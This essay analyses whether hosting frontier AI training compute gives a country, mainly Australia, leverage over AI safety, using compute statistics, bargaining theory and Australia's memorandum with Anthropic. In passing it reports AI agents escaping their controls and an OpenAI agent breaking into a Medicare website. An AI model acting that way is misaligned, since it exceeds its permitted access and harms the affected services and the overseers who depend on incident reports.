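# Does hosting frontier AI compute give a country leverage over AI safety?

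## Compute, hosting and leverage: the terms of the question

Companies train the most capable AI models in very large data centres, most of which are in the United States. Governments elsewhere have begun to compete for these sites, mainly for the investment and jobs. Some officials and policy researchers argue that a host country could also ask the developer for access to its researchers, information about unreleased models, and a part in testing whether those models are safe. Australian officials told a parliamentary inquiry in Canberra that local training would bring the government "access and influence", according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia*. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, discussed the same idea in The Joe Walker Podcast's *The Geostrategic Case for Compute in Australia* (2026).

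The opposing view is that a country's influence over AI safety comes from sources other than hosting. A government may have influence because its market is too large for developers to leave, because its testers are good enough that developers want their help, or because the developer is a company under its law. A host with none of these advantages supplies land and electricity and collects rent. GZERO Media's *Small countries are betting big on AI data centers* warns that such countries could end up "just landlords of the machines behind the AI boom". The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission* to the Australian government similarly argues that data centres on Australian soil do not build AI capability on their own, and that the research outputs, intellectual property and profits could all go offshore. The Academy was writing about research and industry, but its reasoning that hosting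 does not guarantee benefits to the host also applies to safety.

### Training, inference and the gigawatt

Compute means the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models, along with the data centres and power those chips need. A frontier model is one that is among the most capable at the time, and a frontier data centre is one large enough to train such a model or run it for a very large number of users.

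Training and inference are different jobs. In training, chips process vast amounts of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the part of development that takes the most computation, and notes that developers usually keep a cluster's chips close together because communication between distant chips is inefficient. Training compute is therefore concentrated in a few very large sites, along with much of the compute for the research behind each model. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. A developer can run many copies at once and spread them over many sites.

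Training and inference also differ in where they can be done. Heather West, a geotechnology expert at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that training can happen almost anywhere with enough electricity, while inference has to be much closer to its users because small delays matter to them. The flexibility of training is why Trinidad and Tobago, a country of 1.5 million people with plenty of natural gas, could sign agreements with American technology companies for data centres. But if training can happen almost anywhere, that weakens the bargaining position of any country that hosts it, because a developer that dislikes the country's terms can try others.

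The industry measures data centres by the power they draw, with the largest measured in gigawatts (billions of watts). In January 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice New York City's consumption according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. One gigawatt is therefore about a fifth of the city's consumption. Announced gigawatts overstate the power used for computing because they also cover cooling, networks and other equipment. Stanford University's AI Index, as reported in La Nación's *Estos son los países que más albergan centros de datos*, put the capacity of the world's AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, of which the chips drew about 11.8. A quoted figure may refer to the whole site or to the chips alone, so governments should check which is meant.

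### The layers that "hosting" runs together

A country can host a data centre while foreigners own or control nearly everything of interest inside it. The host state is the country where the data centre stands, whoever owns what is in it. The home state is the country whose law governs the developer as a company. For most frontier developers, that is the United States. There are several layers between the land and the model, and each can be subject to a different government.

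Malaysia shows how far apart they can lie. The table describes the Malaysian industry as a whole, not one documented site.

| Layer | What it is | In Malaysia | Government with the most direct hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Site, grid connection, water | Malaysian sites | Malaysia |
| Building | Halls, cooling, cabling | YTL Power, a Malaysian company, among others | Malaysia |
| Chips | Processors and the servers that hold them | Nvidia designs the chips; Taiwan's Gigabyte assembles some of the servers | United States, through export rules |
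| Cloud operator | The firm that rents out computing time | Megaspeed, a Singapore firm with a Malaysian arm | Singapore, and Malaysia for the local arm |
| Developer | The firm that trains or runs a model | Chinese firms that rent the machines remotely | China |
| Model weights | The trained model, stored as a file | The customer's property, which it can copy abroad over a network | China, as long as the developer keeps control of the file |

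People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. The figure is an estimate because Malaysian rules do not require data centres to disclose their end users. Nvidia does require its cloud partners to share some information about their customers, and it caps their Chinese business at 49% of services. The American supplier therefore knew more about who was using the data centres than the Malaysian government did. On 1 December 2026 the investment and trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips", and asked the US for a list of buyers, as The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reported. By then the US already required its permission for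 shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia.

Even some of the hardware left Malaysia. Gigabyte traced a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips found in a Shanghai data centre to a Malaysian customer, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte had shipped the rack to that customer legally in late 2025. Malaysia had required a permit to take American AI chips out of the country since July 2025.

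Malaysia is a weak host partly by choice, since nothing stopped it from writing a disclosure rule for its own data centres. Its example shows that hosting data centres does not automatically give a country knowledge of them, though a host need not stay ignorant. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) equates sovereignty over such infrastructure with operational control, meaning the ability to observe the system, make decisions, validate them and act. Judging by its own minister's evidence, Malaysia fell short on the first of these, observing the system.

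The same separation of layers means that the best-known case for governing AI through compute is of limited use to a host. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is a better point of intervention than data, algorithms or trained models, because governments can detect it, measure it and deny it to users, and because very few companies make the chips. But these properties help different governments. A host is well placed to detect a large site, since the building and its power draw are hard to hide. It can deny the use of chips only by closing or restricting a site it has already attracted. The concentration of the supply chain helps the United States and Taiwan, but not a country that merely buys the chips. Safety testers want to see the trained models, which Sastry and colleagues list among the things that are hard to control because they are so easy to share.

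### Where the world's AI compute is

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, dated 27 October 2026, gives the newest estimate of national shares. Of the AI compute supplied since 2022, 72% ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18% for all other countries together, including any host discussed as a counterweight. The American share also seems to be growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter reporting second-hand, puts it at 60% to 63% a year for 2022 to 2024 and 78% for the first half of 2026.

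These figures rest on customs records and production data, so they show only where chips were recorded as going, and the records are incomplete. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. An older method counts known clusters of chips. Using that method, Epoch AI put the United States' share at about three-quarters of the world total in May 2025 and China's at 15%. The difference between that 15% and the 10% from customs and production data does not show that China's share fell, since the two methods count different things, and the Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the Chinese entries in the cluster data are lower bounds.

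The number of data centres in a country is a poor guide to its AI compute. The same AI Index, as La Nación reports, lists 5,427 data centres in the United States, 523 in the United Kingdom, 449 in China and 314 in Australia, which puts Britain ahead of China. Total power capacity is only a slightly better guide. Computer Weekly's *IDCA datacentres report* gives the United States 43% of the world's capacity for data centres of every kind, far below its share of AI compute, because most countries have ordinary data centres but few have large stocks of AI chips. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Epoch AI's July 2026 count included more than 60 very large AI sites, running or under construction, three of them in China. Together the sites had about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute.

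Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates. This is close to the share located in the United States, but it includes chips that these companies keep abroad. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they train and run models on, Epoch AI notes, and most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. A country could host several per cent of the world's AI compute without hosting any frontier training. Some researchers therefore sort countries by what their compute can be used for. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites a division into a "Compute North" with enough infrastructure to develop models, a "Compute South" equipped mainly to run them, and a "Compute Desert" with neither.

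### What refusal would cost

Leverage is the ability to get a developer or a government to do something it would not otherwise do, because refusing would leave it worse off. A friendly meeting or a favour the developer was glad to grant does not count as leverage.

A host's leverage depends on how much the developer would lose by going to its next-best site. Suppose a government offers land, a grid connection and quick permits, and asks for early access to new models in return. The developer loses almost nothing by refusing if another country offers nearly the same without the request, but it could lose a great deal if power is scarce everywhere and the alternative would open two years later. Once the site is running, the host gains leverage because the developer has sunk money into a place it cannot easily leave, since compute depends on local power, cooling and network links. But by then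 the host has also staked its own money and reputation on the site, and threatening to shut it would alarm every other company the host hopes to attract. Developers want inference sites near users, so a government's leverage over those sites may come more from access to customers in its country than from hosting. That is the kind of market power behind the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond Europe.

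The United States also has leverage over host countries. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes on middle powers, which are countries with some weight in AI but no frontier developer. According to Tom Reed's summary of a June 2026 interview, Leicht expects the United States to keep the upper hand even over countries that make themselves useful, and to have a motive to cut them out. Yet in ASPI's *New Stop the World episode*, he argues that building data centres would guarantee Australia's future access to American models. The two positions are compatible if hosting makes the United States less willing to abandon a country but does not make that country its equal.

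That second argument also concerns access to models rather than safety. Much of the case for hosting is about whether a country's firms and agencies can keep using them. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research centre, proposes making American data-centre construction in Australia conditional on commitments of inference access. The Joe Walker Podcast's *Compute in Australia* compares compute to uranium, whose deposits gave Australia some influence over nuclear politics after it had given up on nuclear weapons. There too, the aim is continued access to frontier AI. Even if such a bargain fully succeeded, the host could still know no more about a model's dangers than any paying customer.

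### From access to a safer outcome

The claim that hosting improves AI safety depends on four steps. First, officials or testers gain access to a model, a site or the people who work on it. Second, they learn something new from that access. Third, the developer makes a different decision because of what they learned, such as delaying a release or adding a safeguard. Fourth, that decision makes harm less likely or less severe.

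Each step can fail even if the one before it succeeds. Abigail Bradshaw, director-general of the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, told the Canberra inquiry that the agency already has access to the most advanced models available. But Information Age reported that it was learning of abnormal behaviour and escapes by AI agents "largely through media reporting and voluntary conversations", so it had access to the models without reliably knowing how they misbehaved elsewhere. Knowing about a flaw may not change the decision to release a model either. Unless a law or contract lets the tester block the release, the developer can weigh a serious flaw against its launch date and decide for itself. Even a changed decision may not make anyone safer if a rival releases an equally dangerous model the same week, or if the fix closes only the route that the testers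 found.

A safer outcome also does not prove that the earlier steps took place. A developer's home government can order it to change course without any involvement from the host country. The same four questions therefore apply to each case.

1. What did the state obtain? Use of a model on public sale is worth much less for safety than tests of an unreleased one, and neither amounts to access to the weights, to the developer's staff or to its records of incidents.

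2. Can the state enforce it? A memorandum of understanding, a written statement of intent between two parties, normally has no legal force. A statute or a licence condition can carry a penalty, though somebody still has to apply it. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, compare what national policies provide on paper and decline to treat a documented commitment as proof that anyone complies.

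3. Would the state have had it without the compute? This is the hardest to answer, because nobody can rerun a negotiation with the data centre removed. The nearest substitute is comparison. If states with little frontier compute obtained the same access, or large hosts went without it, hosting probably was not what secured it.

4. Did a developer change anything as a result? The change has to be specific, such as a postponed release or a new safeguard, and there has to be some reason to link it to the state's access. Timing alone is thin evidence, since a developer that tightens a control after a government test may have planned to do so anyway.

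## The Australian proposal to trade training sites for access to developers

In an interview with The Joe Walker Podcast recorded on 24 August 2026, Janet Egan described how Australia might use its land and electricity to gain influence over AI developers. Egan was the first policy director of Australia's Office of Supply Chain Resilience before she moved to Washington. She treats compute as a supply chain in which Australia could hold a valuable position, and would like the country to have training clusters of several gigawatts by 2030, with the leading developers as partners and no public money. She argues that a developer that trained its models in Australia would find the site hard to replace, so Australia could ask for something in return. She also argues that the developer, with so much at stake in Australia, would speak up for the country in Washington. Egan said more than once that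 she had not worked out the details.

### Why a training site might be hard to replace

Egan starts from the premise that companies do not like to split a training run over more than two jurisdictions, or at most a handful of very large clusters, so each developer will probably train in only one or two countries. Inference sites are more interchangeable because a developer can spread them around the world.

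Training compute is also built in large amounts. Outside researchers estimate that developers spend a third to a half of their compute budgets on training and research, though Egan notes that the companies have not confirmed this. She thinks a developer that picked a second country for training might quickly build five to ten gigawatts there and then keep adding to the same cluster.

This step depends on current engineering practice, which could change. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* looks at distributed training, in which separate data centres work on one model. At the beginning of 2026, Europe had working chips equal to about 123,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors, against roughly 1.4 million in the United States. Distributed training could pool Europe's scattered chips. It would also let a developer spread its training over several host countries, so that it could manage without any one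 of them. Egan accepts that this may happen one day.

Australia would also have to change its copyright law first. According to Egan, American courts have mostly accepted AI training as "fair use", an exception to copyright that depends partly on whether the use undermines a market for licences. A developer that bought licences to train in Australia would be helping to create such a market, and could face claims over everything it has already trained. She therefore calls copyright a red line for the companies. She thinks they would pay into a fund for writers and artists if the payment was not a copyright licence. The advocacy group Good Ancestors has proposed such a fund, together with a separate permit to train in Australia, to which the government could attach conditions. The podcast's host, Joseph Walker, raised the cynical view that companies of this size can afford licences and are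 exaggerating the danger. Neither he nor Egan knew of anyone who had calculated the costs.

Egan said Australia had "a month or months, rather than a year" to act, and that it would lose its leverage if Canada changed its copyright law first. Japan already allows training on copyrighted text and data, and she had heard that it would soon switch on nuclear reactors supplying up to 11 gigawatts. She also said developers could move more of their inference abroad and keep training in the United States. This possibility is the biggest problem for her argument, because developers would then not need a second country for training.

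### What Australia would ask for

Egan wants three things from developers in return for a training site. They would guarantee Australians access to frontier models. They would set aside a small share of the compute for outside researchers working on public-good projects, much as the American government's National AI Research Resource does with publicly funded compute. And they would work closely with the Australian AI Safety Institute, the government's new testing body, and share information with it.

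Most of the terms relevant to safety are in the third request. Egan would have the contract require developers to share information and report incidents, for their internal models as well as those on sale. She told The Joe Walker Podcast that internal models are the most capable and the least safeguarded, and estimated that they are two to three months ahead of public models. The institute would take part in testing, as its British and American counterparts do. Officials would get to know the developers' leading researchers, some of whom are Australians who might move home. She also mentioned binding standards for the companies but did not say what they would require. None of the terms she described would let Australia delay a training run or a release, but they would make the government better informed, and she expected it to refine its demands as it learned.

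Egan suggested enforcing the promise of model access with a large financial penalty and a clause making the developer's use of the compute, and of the energy that runs it, depend on compliance. She did not say whether these would also apply to a developer that failed to report an incident. A lawyer could easily extend them, but that breach would be harder to detect. Australian customers would know the same day if a developer withheld a model, whereas the government might never find out about an internal model that escaped its controls if the developer didn't report it. A penalty deters little when detection is unlikely, so reporting duties would also need some form of inspection.

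The third step of the argument, that the developer would lobby Washington, also works better for access than for safety. If the American government restricted foreign use of a new model, a developer with gigawatts of equipment in Australia would have good reason to ask for an exception, because it would have a contract to honour and sales to protect. It would have much less reason to lobby for the right to tell a foreign government about its own failures, and some developers might be relieved if American officials objected to such reports.

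Egan argues that Australia already has some access to developers but will lose it without hosting compute. Without compute, she said, even the best-researched rules in the world would have no effect, because Australia's market is too small to produce a Brussels effect. In her view, developers are engaging well with the new institute because they hope to build in Australia, and she expects them to lose interest once they have decided to build elsewhere. If she is right, Australia's influence so far, including its memorandum with Anthropic, comes from the prospect of hosting frontier training, which it has not yet done. That influence would last only until developers chose a site. If they chose Australia, the government would then have only the terms in its contract and whatever leverage the finished site gave it.

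### Leicht's thresholds and his bargain over inference

Anton Leicht has approached the same trade from a more sceptical starting point. In 2025 Leicht, in *Datacenter Delusions*, complained that governments were buying compute without deciding what they wanted it for. He described four levels at which it would be useful to a country:

- enough to run particular services at home that are too sensitive, too important or too time-critical to run abroad;
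- enough to run all of the country's inference;
- enough to train specialised models, for example on military or confidential data;
- enough to train frontier models, for which a country would also need scarce talent and an explanation of why nearly everyone else had failed.

Most of the national projects he looked at aimed for the equivalent of 100,000 to 500,000 H100 chips but had no clear plan to reach any of these levels.

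He placed "AI oil states" beyond them. These countries have so much compute that they can export it and influence the world price by holding some back. He suggested a rough threshold of 5% of global supply, about the share of the world's oil that a major oil power produced in the 2010s. The threshold for compute could be higher or lower. Compute exporters have no organisation like OPEC to coordinate them, so each might need a larger share. But nobody can stockpile AI output as they stockpile oil, so a cut would hurt at once and a smaller share might be enough. In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) similarly suggest that a single-digit share could do real damage if the host could credibly take it offline. In 2025 Leicht thought that almost no middle power was on course for 5%, though the Emirati build-out was a possible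 exception.

By 19 June 2026, when Reed interviewed him, Leicht was recommending his own bargain. Developers are short of inference compute, so a middle power should offer to build it quickly, at about a gigawatt in one to two years. In return, the developer would promise in writing to offer the same models in that country as in the United States. Leicht prefers agreements with developers to agreements with the American government, which had brought food safety standards into its technology deal with Britain. Like Egan, he expects the developer to lobby Washington on the host's behalf.

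Tom Reed objected that the developers would be powerless if the American government cut off access in a crisis. Leicht narrowed his claim in reply, saying that equal access insures a country's firms against falling behind American firms that can buy better AI. When the United States restricts a model for security reasons, he said, inference compute helps only a little, and a country gains access mainly by meeting shared security standards. He also said that no data-centre deal yet contained the exchange he was proposing.

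Leicht's bargain leaves out the safety terms that Egan wants. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* lists three dangers for a country that imports its AI: suppliers could raise prices, ration supply or cut the country off. These all concern continuity of service, so a government could protect itself against them all and still learn nothing about how a developer's unreleased models behave.

Leicht's position may have shifted since June. Egan said in August that he had recently told her he was becoming more excited about training compute as well. This is second-hand, and in the June interview he still based his case on inference. A move towards training would bring him closer to Egan on which sites to seek, but he could make it without adopting her safety terms.

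### Merchant's test of what Australia has to offer

Four days before Egan's interview, the United States Studies Centre published *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a report by Hannah Merchant, a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Merchant (2026) argues that Australia will depend on the United States whatever it does, because it can neither develop frontier models nor supply all its own compute. She uses "managed dependence" to mean making the terms of that dependence an explicit aim of policy. She argues that Australia should negotiate with the American government, the developers and the data-centre companies to get models as capable as those available inside the United States and reliable computing for its sensitive uses.

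Merchant tests any asset that Australia might bring to these talks by asking whether the AI supply chain would stop working without it, whether the United States is unable to design around it, and whether there are few other sources. Australia's present data centres fail the third test. American cloud companies have disclosed commitments of about $36.2 billion in India, $18.1 billion in Japan and $16.5 billion in Australia, so Australia is one of several significant inference hosts.

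Merchant thinks training could be different, because new and dangerous capabilities can appear during a training run and the United States would want a host it trusts. Australia belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and already hosts Pine Gap, a joint facility that gathers signals intelligence. Among the other members, only Canada has comparable land and power. Like Egan, Merchant expects the advantage to go to whichever country becomes a training hub first. But she says Australia has yet to take this opportunity, and concludes that none of its assets currently gives it the leverage it needs.

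Australia also falls short on testing skill. Its institute has A$7.5 million a year, compared with the equivalent of A$132 million for the UK AI Security Institute. Merchant proposes that it specialise in national-security evaluations, where Five Eyes membership matters more than budget. The gap also matters for Egan's plan, because even if a contract gave Australia the right to test internal models, the institute would need enough skilled people to find something the developer had missed.

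Australia's role in supplying two processed rare earths, neodymium and praseodymium, is the asset that comes closest to passing Merchant's tests. Australian-owned or Australian-sourced production is projected to make up about 68% of supplies from outside China in 2030. When the American and Australian leaders met in October 2025, they combined a promise to develop a technology agreement with a critical-minerals framework and a reaffirmation of defence ties. Merchant infers that Australia's value in supply chains and defence brought it into the technology talks. On her reading, Australia started negotiating over AI without frontier compute, though it had not yet finalised the agreement.

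### How much compute would be enough

Walker pressed Egan on how much compute Australia would need. She had heard someone else estimate that Australia could realistically have aimed for 20 to 30% of the world's compute. She then assumed that the world would have at least 100 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030, at least 50 of them in the United States. On those figures, Australia's share would be 20 to 30 gigawatts, or 40 to 60% of all AI compute outside the United States. Walker estimated that Australia has about 1.5 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds, so it would need 13 to 20 times that capacity for AI alone.

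Even this calculation favors Australia, because it assumes that the American share falls to half. Epoch AI estimates the American share of supply since 2022 at 72%. If that share held in 2030, only 28 gigawatts would lie outside the United States. Twenty gigawatts would be 71% of that total, and 30 gigawatts would exceed it.

Egan replied to Walker on The Joe Walker Podcast by measuring Australia's share of one developer's training compute instead. OpenAI's internal estimates for 2027 imply about six gigawatts for training, according to a note in the transcript. Hosting half would take three gigawatts, which is double Australia's present capacity but only 3% of Walker's world total for 2030. When Walker asked what an all-out effort could achieve in two or three years, she guessed six gigawatts and added that people would laugh at the figure.

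| Yardstick | Gigawatts | Multiple of Australia's present capacity | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% of world compute in 2030 | 20–30 | 13–20 | Influence comes from market share, and the United States has only half the world's compute |
| Leicht's 5% of world supply | 5 | About 3 | Compute works like oil, and the host can hold it back |
| Half of one developer's training compute in 2027 | 3 | 2 | The developer will put half its training in one foreign country and cannot quickly move it |
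| Egan's guess for an all-out effort | 6 | 4 | Australia builds much faster than it has so far |

The three-gigawatt benchmark is the most attainable, but it would give Australia influence over only one company. Australian officials would learn nothing about Anthropic's internal models from OpenAI's reports, and a rule that slowed one developer would not slow its rivals. Three gigawatts would also be half of the developer's training compute only temporarily. Egan says that the world's stock of compute more than triples each year, so the Australian site would have to keep growing to hold its share. During a dispute, the developer could run its most important work on the other half of its compute, presumably in the United States.

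### What it would cost a developer to go elsewhere

The Carnegie paper offers a way to put a price on losing a host. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt AI data centre over twelve years in ten countries, including Australia. For an American site worth roughly $10 billion over its life, they estimate these losses:

| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
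| Opening one year late | $543 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |

Cheap land and labour make little difference because most of the money goes on chips, which cost about the same everywhere. A host becomes hard to replace mainly by being fast.

By that measure Australia does not look hard to replace. In the model, the United States ranks second to the United Arab Emirates. If American projects take a year longer, it drops to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India, but an American site is still worth more than an Australian site that opens on time. The American figures assume a friendly state such as Texas. The International Energy Agency reports grid queues of up to seven years in northern Virginia and a little over two in Queensland, so the comparison would favour Australia more if a developer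 could not find a site in a state like Texas. Public opposition to data centres in the United States makes that possible, and Egan's case partly depends on it.

If Australia did become faster, the financial benefit would be large. Multiplying the one-year figure by 30 suggests that a year's delay to a three-gigawatt cluster would cost about $16 billion. This extrapolation is crude because the model describes a site too small for frontier training, and its makers call its conclusions tentative. A developer in a race might lose more, because having compute earlier also means having better models earlier.

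Egan's safety terms would be a very small burden on a developer by comparison. Writing incident reports and giving testers access takes staff time and carries some risk of leaks or embarrassment. A developer might worry more about the precedent, since other governments would ask for the same. Still, a host that saved it even a few months could probably ask for these terms. The Carnegie researchers likewise think governments able to shorten approvals will have considerable freedom to shape their deals. Demands that slowed training or delayed a release would be a much larger burden, and Australia's limited advantage would soon be too small to secure them.

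### Whether the host gains power after construction

The argument so far has concerned a developer that has yet to choose where to build. Raymond Vernon, an economist who studied multinational companies, described in the early 1970s how bargaining power shifts to the host government once a company has built. A government that wants a mine offers low taxes and few conditions to attract an investor. Once the company has invested in the mine, it cannot take the mine away, so the government can demand better terms. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain because the original deal goes out of date.

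Egan expects something similar from training compute. She says a developer that has invested in five gigawatts of energy supply will find it much harder to leave than one with scattered inference sites. Phillips-Robins and colleagues likewise argue that a government can more easily regulate, inspect and negotiate with a company that has sunk capital into data centres on its territory.

But a data centre loses its value faster than a mine. The Carnegie paper cites a Bank of America estimate that computing equipment makes up about 80% of the capital cost, and companies replace that equipment every three to six years. A developer that dislikes new Australian demands can decline to install the next generation of chips and let the site fall behind. Training hosts are more exposed to this than inference hosts, because older chips can still answer users' questions long after they are no longer good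 enough to train a frontier model.

If Australia took over a data centre, it would have ageing chips and no assured supply of new ones, because replacements would come from American chip designers under export rules that the US government controls. The developer could also have copied its models to another country beforehand. A government that took over a copper mine would be in a better position, since it could hope to run the mine and sell the copper.

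The site itself would keep some value because a building with a working grid connection is the part that takes longest to replace. A developer that abandoned one would have to queue for power elsewhere. Leicht similarly suggested in 2025 that an AI oil state's lasting strength might lie less in owning chips than in being able to get them running. Each new generation of chips would reopen the negotiation, because Australia would need the chips and the developer would need the power. The host's position improves after construction, as Vernon's theory predicts, but only until the chips next need replacing.

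Developers can also anticipate that a host government may change the terms later. Oil and mining companies learned to ask for fixed terms, compensation if the law changed and arbitration outside the host country, and an AI developer's lawyers would ask for the same protections. The company could keep a spare site elsewhere, or run only inference in Australia. The government would also have a reason not to change the terms, since Egan wants the first project to attract others by showing that Australia can build quickly and with certainty.

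The safest course, then, would be to settle the safety terms at the start, while the developer is still asking for a change in copyright law. Egan proposes putting them in the original contract. Her plan to refine them later is weaker, because a developer whose terms are already fixed could refuse the additions.

### Retaliation from Washington

Walker asked Egan about the hardest case, in which the American government bars developers from offering their best models abroad and Australia responds by cutting a developer off from its Australian compute. The developer complains to the American government, which refuses to make an exception for Australia and punishes it in some other area until Australia restores the developer's access.

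Egan told The Joe Walker Podcast that this was a genuine concern. She compared it with ASML, the Dutch company that makes the lithography machines needed for advanced chips. If the Netherlands used the great leverage it is often said to have through ASML, she expects that a trade war would follow and that the United States would probably win. In a milder case, the United States suspended its technology deal with Britain over unrelated trade disputes, Merchant reports.

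Egan wants Australia to become a valued part of the American supply chain, as it is in intelligence through Pine Gap, rather than to threaten the United States. She says nobody in Washington currently thinks much about Australia when making AI policy, either to include it or to shut it out. She argues that hosting would bring Australia into the discussions, and that it is "very hard to uninvite a friend from a party if they've already arrived". Merchant agrees and calls a threat to withhold assets incoherent for such a close ally, because the assets are valuable to the United States only while it trusts Australia to keep supplying them.

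This answers the worry about retaliation, but it weakens the enforcement clause. A clause that lets Australia cut off a developer's energy is still a threat to withhold, even if it targets a company. If the American government ordered the company to break its promise, Australia would have to either tolerate the breach or shut down an American firm's data centre and face the consequences Walker described. A government that relies on being a trusted partner would probably tolerate the breach. The clause is therefore least reliable when Washington restricts access to a model, which is the situation Egan designed it for.

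The proposal might work better for safety reporting. A developer that hides an incident or keeps testers away from an internal model would usually be acting for its own reasons, not on Washington's orders. Australia could fine it like any other company that broke a contract, and the American government would have less reason to intervene. But if American officials came to treat the behaviour of unreleased models as a national-security secret, the developer could say that its own government had forbidden it to report.

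## Australia's record so far: the Anthropic memorandum and the OpenAI breach

Australia has not signed the contract Egan proposes, but its dealings with AI developers in 2026 give some idea of what the prospect of hosting alone has brought. In April the government signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. In September it learned that an agent belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had broken into a website of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, nearly three months earlier. The agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps on its own, had access to the internet.

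### What Anthropic agreed to

Tim Ayres, the industry minister, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the memorandum in Canberra on 1 April 2026. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the text as *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026). The copy it released under freedom of information law has blank spaces for the signatures, but its clauses match the published text.

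| Clause | Subject | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Law and values | Anthropic commits to upholding Australia's laws and values |
| 2.1 | Safety institutes | "Technical exchanges and collaborations" on capabilities and risks, including with the Australian AI Safety Institute |
| 2.2 | Presence and research | Anthropic will "explore opportunities" to expand in Australia and to work with universities, including on safety research |
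| 3.1 | Economic effects | Both sides draw on Anthropic's data about how people use AI |
| 3.2 | Energy | Anthropic welcomes talks with the government about new power supply and transmission |
| 3.3 | Data centres | Anthropic "will align its Australian operations" with the government's Expectations for data centres |
| 4.1 | Infrastructure | Forecasts of what frontier AI will need in Australia and the wider region |
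| 5.1–5.3 | Local benefits | Support for start-ups, skills and research, some access to Anthropic's infrastructure, and help for public servants adopting AI |

Clause 2.1 matters most for safety and is among the vaguest. It has no main verb and relies on an earlier line in which the parties "intend to cooperate", so it does not commit Anthropic to hold any particular exchange or disclose any particular finding. The memorandum does not mention testing, unreleased models or incident reporting. Clause 3.3 is firmer, because officials could check whether a data centre met the Expectations. But no clause has legal force, because the final paragraphs describe the memorandum as a statement of intent that commits neither party to future arrangements. Anthropic gained no legal rights either, since the same paragraphs rule out preferential treatment in procurement, grants and regulatory decisions.

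The government had released the Expectations on 23 March 2026, nine days before the signing. In a brief for the treasurer's meeting with Amodei, the Australian Treasury (2026) listed some of them: data-centre developers should deal with local communities in good faith, avoid harming energy and water supplies, create jobs for Australians and help build local technical skills. None of these concerns how a model behaves. The Treasury also planned to use the Expectations when it screened foreign investments, which would give them some of the force that the memorandum lacks, because a developer that ignored them could have more trouble getting a data centre approved. The government was therefore already using its position as a host as leverage, but to protect energy and water supplies and secure jobs.

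The departmental emails suggest that officials took the initiative on this clause. In the second week of March, the department's lead negotiator, Simon Writer, asked Anthropic to discuss how the memorandum could recognise the Expectations, according to papers including the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026). The government had not yet published the Expectations, though it had consulted Anthropic while writing them.

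On the day of the signing, Anthropic publicly promised to share its findings on new capabilities and risks with the institute and to take part in joint safety and security evaluations. Sharing findings is a fair reading of the memorandum's "technical exchanges", but the memorandum doesn't mention joint evaluations. *'Better world'*, Wong and Shteyman's report for the Australian news agency AAP, presented both as terms of the agreement, so a reader of the news that day would have thought Australia had secured a right to test.

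Australia may have obtained more detailed terms, in other documents, beyond those in the memorandum's public text. Officials told ministers that the memorandum would work like a "head agreement", under which departments might negotiate specific collaborations on AI safety. They were also discussing a confidentiality deed with Anthropic, which a company would normally want before showing a government unpublished results.

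The same papers include the agenda for a one-hour technical meeting on AI safety between the government and Anthropic. The agenda allotted fifteen minutes in total to how Anthropic supports governments and what the "reporting protocols" would be in a crisis affecting public safety. So officials had seen the need for incident reporting well before OpenAI's email arrived in September, but they left it out of the memorandum.

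### The case for demanding more

Critics noticed the lack of legal force at once. The Australian Financial Review's *Experts Warn Australia Against Settling for Handshakes in AI Data Centre Negotiations* (2026), an opinion article published the next morning, called the result "a non-binding handshake". It argued that every major AI company wanted to build in Australia and needed its land, grid and political stability, so the government should have held out for commitments it could enforce.

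There was plenty of demand for ordinary data centres. Wong and Shteyman mention a A$20 billion investment by Amazon's cloud business, which the federal government announced in June 2025, and 15 projects worth A$51 billion that New South Wales had backed the week before the signing. But the frontier developers also wanted something from the government. A Treasury note valued Anthropic's proposed investment at US$15 billion and described it as "contingent on clarity of copyright settings", according to The Lawyer Mag's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty*. The project depended on the government first making a copyright change that Australian writers and musicians strongly opposed, so the government could not simply attach conditions to it. It could have offered the change in return for binding safety terms, roughly as Egan later proposed, but in April it had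 not decided whether to make the change.

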